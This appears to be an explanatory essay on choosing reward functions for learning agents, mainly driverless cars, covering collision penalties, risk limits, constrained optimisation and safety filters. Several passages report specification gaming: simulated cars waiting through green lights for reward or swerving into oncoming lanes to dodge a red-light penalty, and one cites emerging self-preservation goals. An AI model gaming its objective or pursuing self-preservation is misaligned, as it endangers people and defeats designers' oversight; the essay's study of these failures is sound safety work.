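# Choosing a Utility Function for a Learning Agent So That It Avoids Harm: Predicting Behaviour from the Assigned Objective

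## Choosing a utility function for an agent that learns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it takes highly rewarded actions more often. Engineers use it to train game players, robots, driving software and language models. The designer sets the agent's objective by deciding which events earn reward and how much, but the agent's behaviour is learned in training. A designer who wants a vehicle to avoid hitting pedestrians therefore has to predict how a given objective will lead the vehicle to behave.

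### Principals, agents and utilities

Economists call the person or organisation that delegates a task the principal, and whoever carries it out the agent. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) applies "agent" to anything that it is useful to describe as pursuing goals, such as a driver, a university or a robot. The principal of a learning machine is whoever chooses its objective and bears the consequences. For a driverless car, this is usually the manufacturer. "Designer" here means the same as "principal".

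The principal's utility, U, ranks outcomes by how much the principal values them. The delegated utility, u, is the function the principal gives the agent, and it may differ from U by mistake or on purpose.

The assumption that U includes harm to other people is important. Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, where a system serves its operator regardless of its effect on third parties, from social alignment, where it serves everyone it affects. In one of their examples, an engineer builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement, finds that it polarises its users, and leaves it running. The system is directly aligned, because it does what its operator wants, but it is not socially aligned. Similarly, if a manufacturer's U leaves out harm to pedestrians, no choice of u will protect them from the manufacturer, and that protection has to come from law and regulation.

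The standard justification for ranking outcomes by a single number is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) restates it for histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. The theorem applies if the principal can compare any two gambles over histories and never prefers in a circle. Mixing the same third gamble into both sides of a comparison must also leave the preference unchanged. Finally, for any three ranked outcomes, there must be odds at which a gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Under these conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value reproduces all of the principal's preferences. It is unique up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, so only the relative sizes of differences in utility are meaningful.

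The break-even condition needs the most attention where lives are at stake. A principal who likes saving time, but would not accept even a tiny probability of a death in exchange for it, violates the condition, so no utility function of this kind can represent that principal's preferences.

### States, policies and returns

The usual mathematical description of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, write it as a list of five things:

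- S, the set of states the world can be in
- A, the set of actions open to the agent
- T(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s
- r, the reward function
- H, the horizon, or number of steps

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities of acting, in each situation. The return is the total reward over time, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

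return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

An optimal policy is one that maximises the expected return. Removing the reward function leaves the world model, M, which contains facts about the environment but not about what is good.

The discount can greatly reduce the weight an agent gives to future harm. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a collision twenty seconds ahead has only about 13% of the weight of a collision now.

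A utility function over whole histories also can't always be broken up into rewards for single steps. Bowling and colleagues prove that it can exactly when a fifth condition holds along with the other four. The fifth condition is that adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor, called the discount, that depends only on that step. Their result also covers the case where a designer holds the preferences and a separate agent does the learning.

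### A vehicle at a crossing

A driverless car approaches a crossing where a pedestrian stands near the kerb. The car can yield, which delays it by 5 seconds and carries no risk, or pass without delay, with a 1 in 100,000 probability of hitting the pedestrian. (These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.) The state records the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian, the actions are *yield* and *pass*, and the collision probability is part of T. A policy gives the probability of yielding in each state.

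Over a million encounters, a fleet that always passes hits about ten people, and a fleet that always yields waits for a total of 5 million seconds, or roughly 58 days. Which policy is better depends on U, but the cars' behaviour depends on u and on their training. If u counts only seconds, passing scores 0 and yielding scores −5, so the optimal policy is to pass every time. Adding a collision penalty to u makes yielding optimal only if the penalty is large enough.

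### The designer's problem

Let L stand for the learning process. It takes a delegated utility and an environment and returns a policy, L(u, M). The designer's problem is then:

choose u to maximise E[U(h)], where h is the history that results from running the policy L(u, M) in M.

The delegated utility u appears only inside L, and nothing in the formula requires it to resemble U. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, make the same point about training language models, where the principal is interested in the rewards only for the behaviour they induce.

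So a forecast such as "give the car this utility and it will yield" is a claim about L, not about u alone. Korinek and Balwit describe a dualism between goals and actions, in which fully specifying an agent's goals in a given environment also specifies its actions, except where there are ties. This holds for an ideal agent, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that even an optimal agent could associate one reward function with several policies. If u ranks yielding and passing equally, then always yielding, always passing and tossing a coin are all optimal, and u does not determine which the car will adopt.

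Real learners add a larger difficulty because they may not be optimal. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eureka* that the same reward may perform very differently under the same algorithm when only the settings differ, so a forecast of the agent's behaviour is incomplete if it leaves out the settings.

The formal statement of all this is older than the present interest in AI safety. In 2010 Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, gave it an evolutionary form. A fitness function scores an agent's whole lifetime. The optimal reward function is the one that maximises the expected fitness of the history an agent produces while learning from that reward, averaged over the environments it might meet. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues restate this as the reward design problem, which has four components:

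- r*, the true reward function
- M̃, a world model
- R̃, the set of proxy reward functions the designer can choose from
- π(· | r̃, M̃), an agent model, which gives the probability of each course of events when the agent has proxy reward r̃ in world M̃

In the terms used above, r* is U, r̃ is u, and the agent model is the designer's picture of L. In the definition, the designer *believes* that an agent of this kind will operate in this world, and picks the proxy that does best by r* if that belief is true. The designer could be wrong about the learner, the environment, or both.

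The earliest experiments on the problem suggest that copying U into u as faithfully as possible is not the safe course. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, put simulated agents on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for each time step on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The experimenters tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best of them gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so it penalised thirst, which the fitness function does not include. Every other reward function that beat the best fitness-based one also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered too. Performance peaked when the two rewards differed by 0.04, and some functions rewarded quenched thirst so much that the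 agents kept drinking and gathered little fitness.

These agents used Q-learning, which finds an optimal policy if it runs for long enough. They did not have that long, and a penalty for thirst presumably steered them towards water before they had learned why it was useful. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) state the general lesson in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* that when agents are limited, a designer can gain by giving them goals different from the designer's own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat the designer as the limited party, who picks u ≠ U by mistake. Both cases occur, so a mismatch between u and U is not in itself evidence of bad design, and an agent may still behave badly when the two are the same.

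### Running the learning process instead of predicting it

In practice most designers run L and look at the result rather than forecast it. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said that the results were sub-optimal. Their system, Eureka, automates the trials. A language model writes candidate reward functions as code, the system trains an agent on each, a separate fitness function F scores the trained agents, and the language model revises the best candidate. Eureka tests 400 reward functions for each task, with 16 candidates per round, five rounds per search and five searches. Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, even though earlier engineers had tuned the training settings to suit the human rewards.

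This is impressive, but it depends on a simulator and a trustworthy F. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) tries to remove the second requirement by having language models derive the performance measures from a written description of the task. The method could match or beat Eureka, but the average candidate reward failed, and good ones appeared only over repeated runs. Four hundred attempts are acceptable when failure means that a simulated robot drops a pen, but not when they involve pedestrians on a public road. A simulator can replace the road only to the extent that its pedestrians behave like real ones.

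Agarwal and colleagues treat the map from rewards to trained behaviour as a black box that the principal cannot see into. They set the rewards, observe samples of the trained agents' behaviour, and adjust the rewards. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) ask whether models from earlier training can be used to predict the trained policy for a new reward without training on it.

Theorists often simplify by replacing L with perfect maximisation. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) do so explicitly in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their agent executes the policy that maximises the proxy reward given full knowledge of the environment, and they score that policy by the true reward. The proxy can be hand-written code, a model fitted to human choices, or a function derived from a written constitution, and the term "delegated utility" covers all of these. The assumption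 of perfect maximisation suits the extremely capable agents they want to study. For a car with a finite training budget, it shows only what u would produce if learning were perfect.

### How this differs from employing someone

Economists have studied the principal-agent problem for decades. In this problem, a principal delegates authority to an agent whose actions may not reflect the principal's interests. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats the misalignment of an AI system as an instance of this problem. The two are similar but have different starting points.

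A taxi firm's human driver has interests of his own, such as getting home early, and the firm cannot see what he does at every crossing. It can fine him after a collision, fit a camera, or pay him by the hour instead of by the trip, but it cannot change how much he minds being late. With a driverless car, the firm itself chooses how heavily the car's utility function penalises delay. Korinek and Balwit generalise this contrast, noting that economists take both parties' goals as given and study how to supply incentives, whereas in AI the question is which goals to supply.

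Some of the economist's best tools have no obvious counterpart for machines. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) notes that a principal can sometimes solve the whole incentive problem by selling the project to the agent for a lump sum. The agent then keeps all the returns, so he has every reason to choose well if he is risk-neutral and can afford the price. This wouldn't work with a car, because it has no money to buy the project and no prior interests for the returns to satisfy.

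Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, however, do not think the contrast is very deep. An AI system and its designer share a goal in principle, but their interests conflict once the stated reward departs from the true one. They expect this to happen for much the same reasons that contracts have gaps: nobody thinks of every contingency, drafting is costly, and some things that matter are hard to write down in a usable form. Korinek and Balwit also see an underlying equivalence. They see incentives as a workaround for a principal who has little power to alter the agent's architecture, and programmers who must build on old software are often in that position too.

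*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that AI agents under delegation show the same hidden information and conflicting goals that economists study, and that custom reward signals have not stopped goals of self-preservation from emerging. If so, L can return a policy with aims that nobody wrote into u. This is a serious objection to the view that the written objective determines how the agent will behave. The car still differs from an employee, because the principal set up the process that produced the unwanted aims and can run it again with a different u, which a taxi firm cannot do with a driver.

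Agarwal and colleagues say that an agent has an "incentive" towards a behaviour only when the training signal locally raises the probability of that behaviour. In this sense, a reward for speed can give the car an incentive to pass even if the car does not reason about rewards.

A forecast of the car's behaviour can fail in three ways. The policy that maximises u may not be what the principal wanted, for example if u counts seconds but not collisions. Other people may react to u, for example if pedestrians learn that the cars always stop and so begin to step out without looking. Training may also fail to produce the policy that maximises u, so a car with a good objective can still drive through the crossing when it should have stopped.

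## Collision penalties and limits on collision risk

The simplest way to make a driverless car avoid pedestrians is to subtract points from its utility when it hits one. The size of that penalty determines how much collision risk the car will accept to save time.

Suppose u subtracts one point for each second of delay and C points for a collision. At the crossing described above, yielding causes a 5-second delay and passing carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of a collision. Yielding therefore scores −5, and passing scores −C/100,000 on average. These scores are equal when C is 500,000, so the optimal policy is always to pass if C is below 500,000 and always to yield if C is above it.

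Changing the penalty has no effect unless the change crosses that threshold. Raising C from 1,000 to 400,000 leaves the risk to pedestrians at this crossing unchanged, but raising it from 400,000 to 600,000 changes the car's behaviour. A designer who tries a few values and sees no difference could easily conclude that the penalty doesn't matter.

If yielding at a crossing delays the car by D seconds, the car yields when the collision probability is greater than D/C. With C at 500,000, it accepts a risk of up to 1 in 100,000 to save five seconds, and up to 12 in 100,000 to save a minute. A city has many crossings with different risks and delays, so as C rises, cars start yielding at one crossing after another and the fleet's overall collision rate falls in many small steps.

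C also sets how many seconds of waiting are as bad as a collision. At 500,000, a collision is as bad as waiting just under six days. To find a more defensible figure, a designer could express everything in money, as Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*. They cite the US Department of Transportation's 2020 value of a statistical life, $11.6 million. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour (an assumed figure), that equals about 2.1 billion seconds. C should then be about 2.1 billion if every collision is fatal, or 210 million if one in ten is, before counting injuries. Either value makes yielding at the crossing the better choice by a wide margin. Knox and colleagues present this method only as a promising direction, because some things are harder to price. For example, the penalties for breaking traffic law include fines, time lost in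 court and sometimes prison.

### Indifference points

The same reasoning can be run backwards to find out how much risk an existing utility function tolerates. Knox and colleagues compare three outcomes of a planned trip: the car reaches its destination, it crashes halfway there, or it stays parked. If staying parked ranks between the other two, there is some probability of success, p, at which setting out is exactly as good as staying put:

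G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

G is the total utility of an outcome, and p is the indifference point. A policy whose success rate is below p scores worse than not driving.

For example, suppose that a successful trip scores +100, a crash −900 and staying parked 0. Then 0 = 100p − 900(1 − p), which gives p = 0.9. Knox and colleagues convert this into a distance:

km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a successful trip

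At p = 0.9 there are nine successful trips for every crash, and the crashed car covers half its route. If each trip is 10 km long, the car travels 95 km per collision. This utility function therefore ranks a car that crashes every 100 km above one that stays in the garage, even though the penalty for a crash is nine times the reward for a success.

Human drivers do far better than that. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, cite estimates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km or so in the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco, where conditions are harder. If success is still worth +100, a crash would have to score about −8 million to move the indifference point to the national figure, and about −248,000 to move it to the San Francisco figure.

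An indifference point marks the worst driving that the utility function would still rank above not driving. It is a minimum standard rather than a forecast, and a trained car may crash much less often because avoiding crashes also raises its score.

### An audit of published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues applied these tests to research on reinforcement learning for driving. They surveyed 19 papers, most of them from leading robotics and machine learning venues, and examined 10 closely. Only one of the 10 fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and stopping conditions, so Knox and colleagues had to write to the other papers' authors for the missing details. They could calculate the relevant scores for nine of the 10.

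Seven of the nine reward functions ranked crashing halfway to the destination above staying parked. Even under the most cautious of the nine, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 would have been acceptable. (The crash rate for drunk teenagers is an estimate that applies a 37-fold increase in risk to the sober rate for that age group.) Road standards are a fair test of all but one of the nine, which came from a racing video game. The survey describes the field before 2022.

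The reward functions in their appendix show how this happens. In one by Chen and colleagues, driving at 5 metres per second earns 4.9 points every tenth of a second and a collision loses 10. About two tenths of a second of driving earns enough to offset the collision penalty, so the main deterrent is that a collision ends the episode and so prevents further reward. Isele and colleagues, studying intersections with blocked views, gave −0.01 points for every fifth of a second, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Five seconds of delay loses 0.25 points, so if discounting is ignored, a car trained on this reward would accept a collision risk of up to 2.5% to save five seconds. It would never stop at the imaginary crossing, where the risk is 1 in 100,000.

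Probably none of these researchers thought that saving five seconds justified a 2.5% risk of a collision. They seem to have chosen the numbers to get the learning algorithm to work.

### Reward shaping and trial and error

A car that earns points only on arrival may go a long time without learning anything useful. Designers therefore often add rewards for behaviour they think will help, which is called reward shaping. One example is the penalty for thirst in the grid experiments of Singh and colleagues.

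Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers, and arguably in two more. Designers had rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, keeping away from other vehicles, steering straight and not changing lanes. Each is usually good driving, but not always. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room.

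Knox and colleagues answer the objection that every part of a utility function can conflict with every other part, as when a penalty on fuel use discourages hard acceleration that would avoid a crash. They argue that fuel matters to the principal, so if the weights are right, trading it against other things that matter to the principal leads to a better outcome overall. Lane changes don't matter in themselves, so a car that avoids them at the expense of something that does matter has done worse. Safe methods of shaping guarantee that the added rewards don't change which policies are optimal. None of the eight closely examined papers that used shaping discussed such a guarantee, or even separated the shaping from the true reward.

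In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained cars in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, with an existing reward function called Roach. Roach rewards a car for matching a target speed set by a simple rule, and the target at a red light is zero. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so some of the cars learned to stay stopped through a green light and collect more reward when it turned red again. In most training runs the cars eventually stopped doing this, but they still slowed down as they approached green lights.

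Rewards for safety can have the same problem. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists, among the reward terms in use, a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a car would also receive while parked.

Designers then adjust the weights until the trained car looks right. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they chose their rewards had used trial and error. This matters for safety because the resulting weights suit one learning algorithm, training time and environment, and their effects elsewhere are unknown. A collision penalty chosen this way is also poor evidence of how much risk anyone considers acceptable. Knox and colleagues do accept trial and error for tuning shaping rewards, if the designer keeps them separate. They also accept it when watching the car teaches the designer something new about good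 driving.

Since then, language models have taken over much of the tuning, as in the Eureka system. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods under matched conditions and finds diminishing returns from extra rounds, probably because most of the rewards are weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. Good scores also did not guarantee good behaviour. On a set of humanoid robot tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies got more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but human raters judged the movements of all nine unnatural, though there were only two raters. In another test, a simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

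### The agent that never moves

The usual objection to replacing a collision penalty that is too small with an enormous one is that the car would learn to stay parked. An untrained car drives badly, so staying parked really is the better choice at that stage.

In the crossing example, suppose the penalty is 500,000 and an untrained car hits the pedestrian once in every hundred attempts to pass. Passing scores −5,000 on average and yielding scores −5, so the car learns to yield. It therefore never gets the practice at judging gaps that might have reduced its risk to one in a million, at which point passing would score −0.5 and be the better choice.

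Cornelisse and colleagues describe how a car learns to freeze during training. A car acting at random is much more likely to hit something than to reach its goal, so most of its early experience is negative. The algorithm then makes the actions that led to collisions, such as accelerating, less likely, and the car freezes before it has discovered that driving can earn a reward. Their remedies are to make the car explore more, or to remove it from the simulation when it collides, without a penalty, so that it can earn the reward for arriving only by driving safely. Jaeger and colleagues likewise warn that a collision penalty must be small enough not to punish a car for starting to drive early in training.

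*DriveMind* (2025) reports two kinds of overcaution. One earlier reward function gave −1 for a collision and nothing for anything else, so staying still is an optimal policy and better training cannot fix it. Another gave progress a weight of 1 and collisions a weight of 5, yet the cars were often too cautious. A ratio of five to one is extremely lenient by the standards of the indifference test, so a collision weight far below the one a reasonable principal would choose can still make a particular algorithm overcautious.

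Knox and colleagues reply that the objection rests on confusing the goal with the training method. How large the penalty can be before the car stops driving depends on how well it currently drives, but the principal's view of acceptable risk does not. They suggest giving the car a good starting policy, or beginning with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. The temporarily reduced penalty is then a form of shaping, and it does no lasting harm because it ends before training does. This seems right in principle, though they leave showing that it works in practice to later research.

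A newer technique may have a similar effect. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a single network to control many simulated cars, each with a collision weight drawn at random between 0 and 1. The network receives the weight as an input, so the designer can choose a value after training. They did this to fill the simulated streets with drivers ranging from very careful to nearly indifferent to collisions, but it also lets the network gather experience at low weights and later run at the highest.

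### Driving rewards in 2025 and 2026

More recent reward functions are often simpler, but they do not clearly discourage collisions more strongly. Cornelisse and colleagues trained simulated road users, meant for testing driverless cars, with a reward for reaching a goal and penalties for colliding or leaving the road. An agent that collides can continue to its goal. Jaeger and colleagues replaced the many terms of older rewards with the percentage of the route completed, and a collision ends the episode. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) penalises hitting a pedestrian or cyclist more than hitting a vehicle. Sisask and colleagues reward the agent for reaching waypoints about five seconds apart and penalise faster collisions more.

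The table applies the tests of Knox and colleagues to these four, without discounting and leaving out minor terms. A parked car scores 0.

| Reward function | Success | Collision penalty | Trip with a crash | Crash rate at which driving and parking tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornelisse and colleagues | +1 | −0.75 | +0.25 (collides, then arrives) | Driving wins even with one collision on every trip |
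| Jaeger and colleagues | +100 | −1 | +49 (crashes halfway) | Driving wins even if every trip ends in a crash halfway |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning* | +25 | −15 (pedestrian) | −15 | One crash per 1.1 trip lengths |
| Sisask and colleagues, strictest setting | +2 (eight waypoints) | −2 (at 10 m/s) | −1 (crashes halfway) | One crash per trip length |

Two of the four rewards rank a trip with a crash above staying parked, as seven of the nine older ones did. The other two pass that test but would still rank driving above parking if the car crashed on 60% of its trips. Because a crashed trip covers only half the route, the table lists this rate as about one crash per trip length. These are a few examples, not a new audit, and a research team may have other safeguards outside the reward. Still, all four rewards would favour driving even at a crash rate well above the drunk teenager's.

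Some designs close the gap in other ways. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores the car over a stretch of 3.2 seconds. If the car collides at any point in that stretch, its score is −5 and it gets no credit for anything that might have followed, so earlier progress within the stretch can't offset a crash. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) draws the fixed part of its collision penalty at random from between 0 and 3, and adds a tenth of the car's speed in metres per second. At the top of that range, a collision at 10 metres per second loses the car 4 points, while reaching a goal earns 1.

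Discounting weakens the deterrent effect of ending the episode after a collision. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, as in the training setup of Jaeger and colleagues, waiting five seconds reduces the value of all later rewards to about 60%. If the only consequence of a collision is the loss of future reward, a car that maximises the discounted return would accept a collision risk of nearly 40% to avoid the wait. Their one-point collision penalty lowers this figure only slightly, though their reward also includes penalties for risky driving that should lower it further.

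Cars trained with rewards like these often drive well, and even a reward function that would tolerate a crash every few hundred metres can produce a car that hardly ever crashes. The agents of Cornelisse and colleagues reached their goals 99.8% of the time in 10,000 new scenarios, and only 0.44% of the agents collided. The scenarios last at most nine seconds, so this is still roughly one collision per half hour of driving. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, 2025) reports that Gigaflow, a system trained on 1.6 billion km of driving among copies of itself, averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. Sisask and colleagues, who modelled their reward on Gigaflow's, report that Gigaflow drove more than 3 million km between incidents.

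This is probably because most collisions gain the car nothing. On an open road it loses almost no time by avoiding other vehicles, so even a tiny penalty is enough once it has learned how. The size of the penalty matters when caution would delay the car much more, as when a pedestrian stands at the kerb and the car must either wait or risk a collision. Low collision rates in ordinary traffic are therefore weak evidence that the penalty is large enough to make the car wait for the pedestrian.

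### Setting a limit on risk

Instead of putting a price on collisions, a designer can set a limit on how often they happen and let the car save as much time as it can within that limit. The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost function and a limit d to the model described earlier:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π, and J_C(π) is its expected total cost. At the crossing, let the cost be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and let d be one in a million per encounter.

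If the car passes with probability q, its collision risk is q/100,000 and its average delay is 5(1 − q) seconds. The risk reaches the limit when q is 0.1. The best policy is therefore to pass at random 10% of the time and yield otherwise, for an average delay of 4.5 seconds. Over a million encounters, a fleet following this policy would hit one person on average.

The best policy can involve tossing a coin because the problem is constrained. According to *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy without randomness, but a constrained one may not. With a single constraint, some mixture of two non-random policies is optimal, according to a theorem quoted in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025). Here the two policies are always passing and always yielding.

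No fixed penalty per collision makes this mixture the only optimal policy. If the penalty is below 500,000, the car scores highest by always passing, and if it is above 500,000, by always yielding. At exactly 500,000, passing and yielding score the same, so the 10% mixture is optimal, but so is always passing, which carries ten times the permitted risk.

### Adjusting the penalty automatically

The standard way to solve a constrained problem is to turn the limit back into a penalty and let an algorithm adjust its size. The combined objective, called the Lagrangian, is:

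L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is the penalty weight. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) trains the policy quickly and changes λ slowly. In outline, each round has three steps:

1. Hold λ fixed and train the policy to maximise the reward minus λ times the cost.
2. Estimate the cost of the trained policy, J_C(π).
3. Add η(J_C(π) − d) to λ, where η is a step size, and replace λ with 0 if the result is negative.

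The penalty rises while the policy is too risky and falls when it has risk to spare.

At the crossing, λ starts at 0 and η is 10 billion. η has to be large because the risks are so small. At first the car passes every round, and its risk exceeds the limit by nine in a million, so λ rises by 90,000 per round. After six rounds λ is 540,000 and the car switches to yielding. Its risk is now one in a million below the limit, so λ falls by 10,000 per round until it drops below 500,000. The car then passes for one round, λ rises by 90,000, and the car goes back to yielding. If ties go to yielding, each cycle from then on has one round of passing and nine of yielding.

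Averaged over many rounds, the car passes 10% of the time, which is the right answer, but no single round produces a policy that does so. A designer who stops training and installs the latest policy gets a car that always yields or one that always passes. To get the mixture, the designer has to save policies from many rounds and have the car choose among them at random. Or the designer can stop as soon as the limit holds, which here means accepting a car that always yields and loses half a second per encounter. Neural networks usually change more gradually, so they may stay near the mixture, but nothing in the objective keeps them there.

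The multiplier's best value measures how much performance would improve per unit of extra collision risk allowed. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves that, for any policy that meets the limit with room to spare, this value is at most the performance that policy loses relative to the best permitted one, divided by the room to spare. Always yielding loses half a second and has one in a million to spare, so the bound is 0.5/0.000001, or 500,000, which is also the exact value here. Exceeding the limit by one in a million can therefore save at most half a second per encounter. A principal who thinks that is far too little to gain for the extra risk should probably tighten the limit.

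The same result suggests that, instead of penalising individual collisions, the designer could penalise only the amount by which the policy's average risk exceeds the limit. If that penalty is greater than 500,000, passing 10% of the time is the unique best policy. But the designer can't apply it after a single encounter, because it depends on how the car behaves across all of them.

### Spending the risk budget

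A limit on average risk lets the car take more risk at some crossings if it takes less at others. Suppose half of all crossings have a clear view, and the risk of passing there is 1 in 10 million. At the other half, parked vans hide the pavement and the risk is 1 in 100,000. The delay is five seconds at both, and the limit is still an average of 1 in a million.

The best policy passes at every clear crossing, because doing so saves time and adds very little risk. That leaves almost all of the allowed risk for the crossings with vans, where the car can pass 19% of the time, compared with 10% when all crossings were dangerous. Adding safer crossings to the route therefore nearly doubles the risk to people at the dangerous ones, to 1.9 in a million, while the average stays within the limit.

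If only one crossing in twenty has parked vans, the car can pass at every one of those crossings and use only 60% of the budget, so the limit no longer protects the people there.

A fixed penalty doesn't have this effect. With C at 600,000, the car yields at every crossing with parked vans, however many safe crossings there are elsewhere. But a fixed penalty doesn't cap total collisions, which can rise with more dangerous streets or more traffic. Whether pooling is acceptable depends on U. A principal who wants only to keep total injuries below some figure has no reason to object to pooling. One who thinks each pedestrian is entitled to a certain level of protection needs a limit that applies at each crossing.

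### Limits for each situation

Such a limit can be written in formal logic. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) separate an agent's mission from its norms. The reward describes the mission, such as getting from A to B quickly. A formula in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, describes what the agent ought to ensure along the way. The formulas can include probabilities, so a norm might require the car to have at least a 0.999999 probability of getting past the crossing without hitting anyone. A policy is feasible if its behaviour satisfies the formula, and the algorithm looks for the feasible policy with the highest reward.

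The same logic can also require the limit to hold in every situation the car reaches, because it allows one probability statement to be nested inside another. This would stop the car from offsetting dangerous crossings with safe ones.

They are motivated partly by doubts about rewards in general. They cite results showing that a single number cannot capture some common goals, which fits the earlier point about principals who will not accept any risk of death to save time. They also point out that a single reward meant to balance many obligations and permissions is easy to get wrong. Their own method finds a policy that small changes cannot improve, which may not be the best one overall. It also considers only policies without randomness, so at the crossing it could not find the 10% mixture and would have to settle for always yielding. That may be a minor loss, since many people would rather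 not have a car decide at random whether to yield to them.

The probability threshold may also look arbitrary. Makarova and Abbas reply that engineers often derive such figures from component failure rates and a wider safety case.

A limit on the risk in each situation works only if the car can estimate that risk on the spot, including the risk from rare dangers that it may hardly have met in training. The designer must also decide what counts as one situation. A car that makes ten decisions a second, each with a permitted risk of one in a million, could run a risk of nearly one in 100,000 within a single second. A strict limit also applies no matter how long the car has to wait. If the risk is 1.1 in a million and the limit is one in a million, the car would have to wait, for an hour if necessary.

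In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) describe a related approach called lexicographic methods, which consider objectives strictly in order of importance. If safety came first without qualification, the car would accept any delay for the slightest reduction in risk and might never set off. The version they discuss therefore gives each objective a threshold for what is good enough. For safety, that threshold works much like a limit on risk, and the designer has to choose it by hand.

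### Rules that override the policy

Another option is to leave the car's learning unrestricted and have a separate program check the policy's commands before the car carries them out. Abouelazm and colleagues describe Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas that can be added as a layer on top of a car's planning software. It calculates the worst-case time to a collision for braking, lateral movement and yielding, and keeps the car out of critical situations. Such a rule needs no penalty weight, and an inspector can read it. In 2024, Abouelazm and colleagues knew of no leading reinforcement learning method for driving that used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

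Such a filter can guarantee safety only if it detects the pedestrian, its assumed worst case covers what the pedestrian actually does, and a safe action is still available when it intervenes. A filter that assumes nobody runs faster than 3 metres per second offers no guarantee for someone who runs at 5. But if it assumes that anyone near the kerb might jump out at any moment, the car may hardly move on a busy street.

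A rule covers only the behaviour it specifies. In the simulator of Sisask and colleagues, a traffic light was a coloured line across the lane, and a car lost points for crossing the line while it was red. Some cars learned to drive around the line by pulling into the oncoming lane. The researchers attributed about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they observed in tests to this manoeuvre. Their rule was a penalty, but a filter that checked only for crossing the line would also have allowed it.

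### Guarantees about the trained policy

The methods so far say what a policy should satisfy, but a learning algorithm has to judge policies from limited data, and it can be wrong. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, place the requirement on the algorithm itself:

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the training data, a(D) is the policy that the algorithm returns, and g measures undesirable behaviour, where values above 0 are unacceptable. The user chooses g and δ. δ is the allowed chance that the algorithm returns an unacceptable policy, not the chance of a collision. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that meet such requirements Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels.

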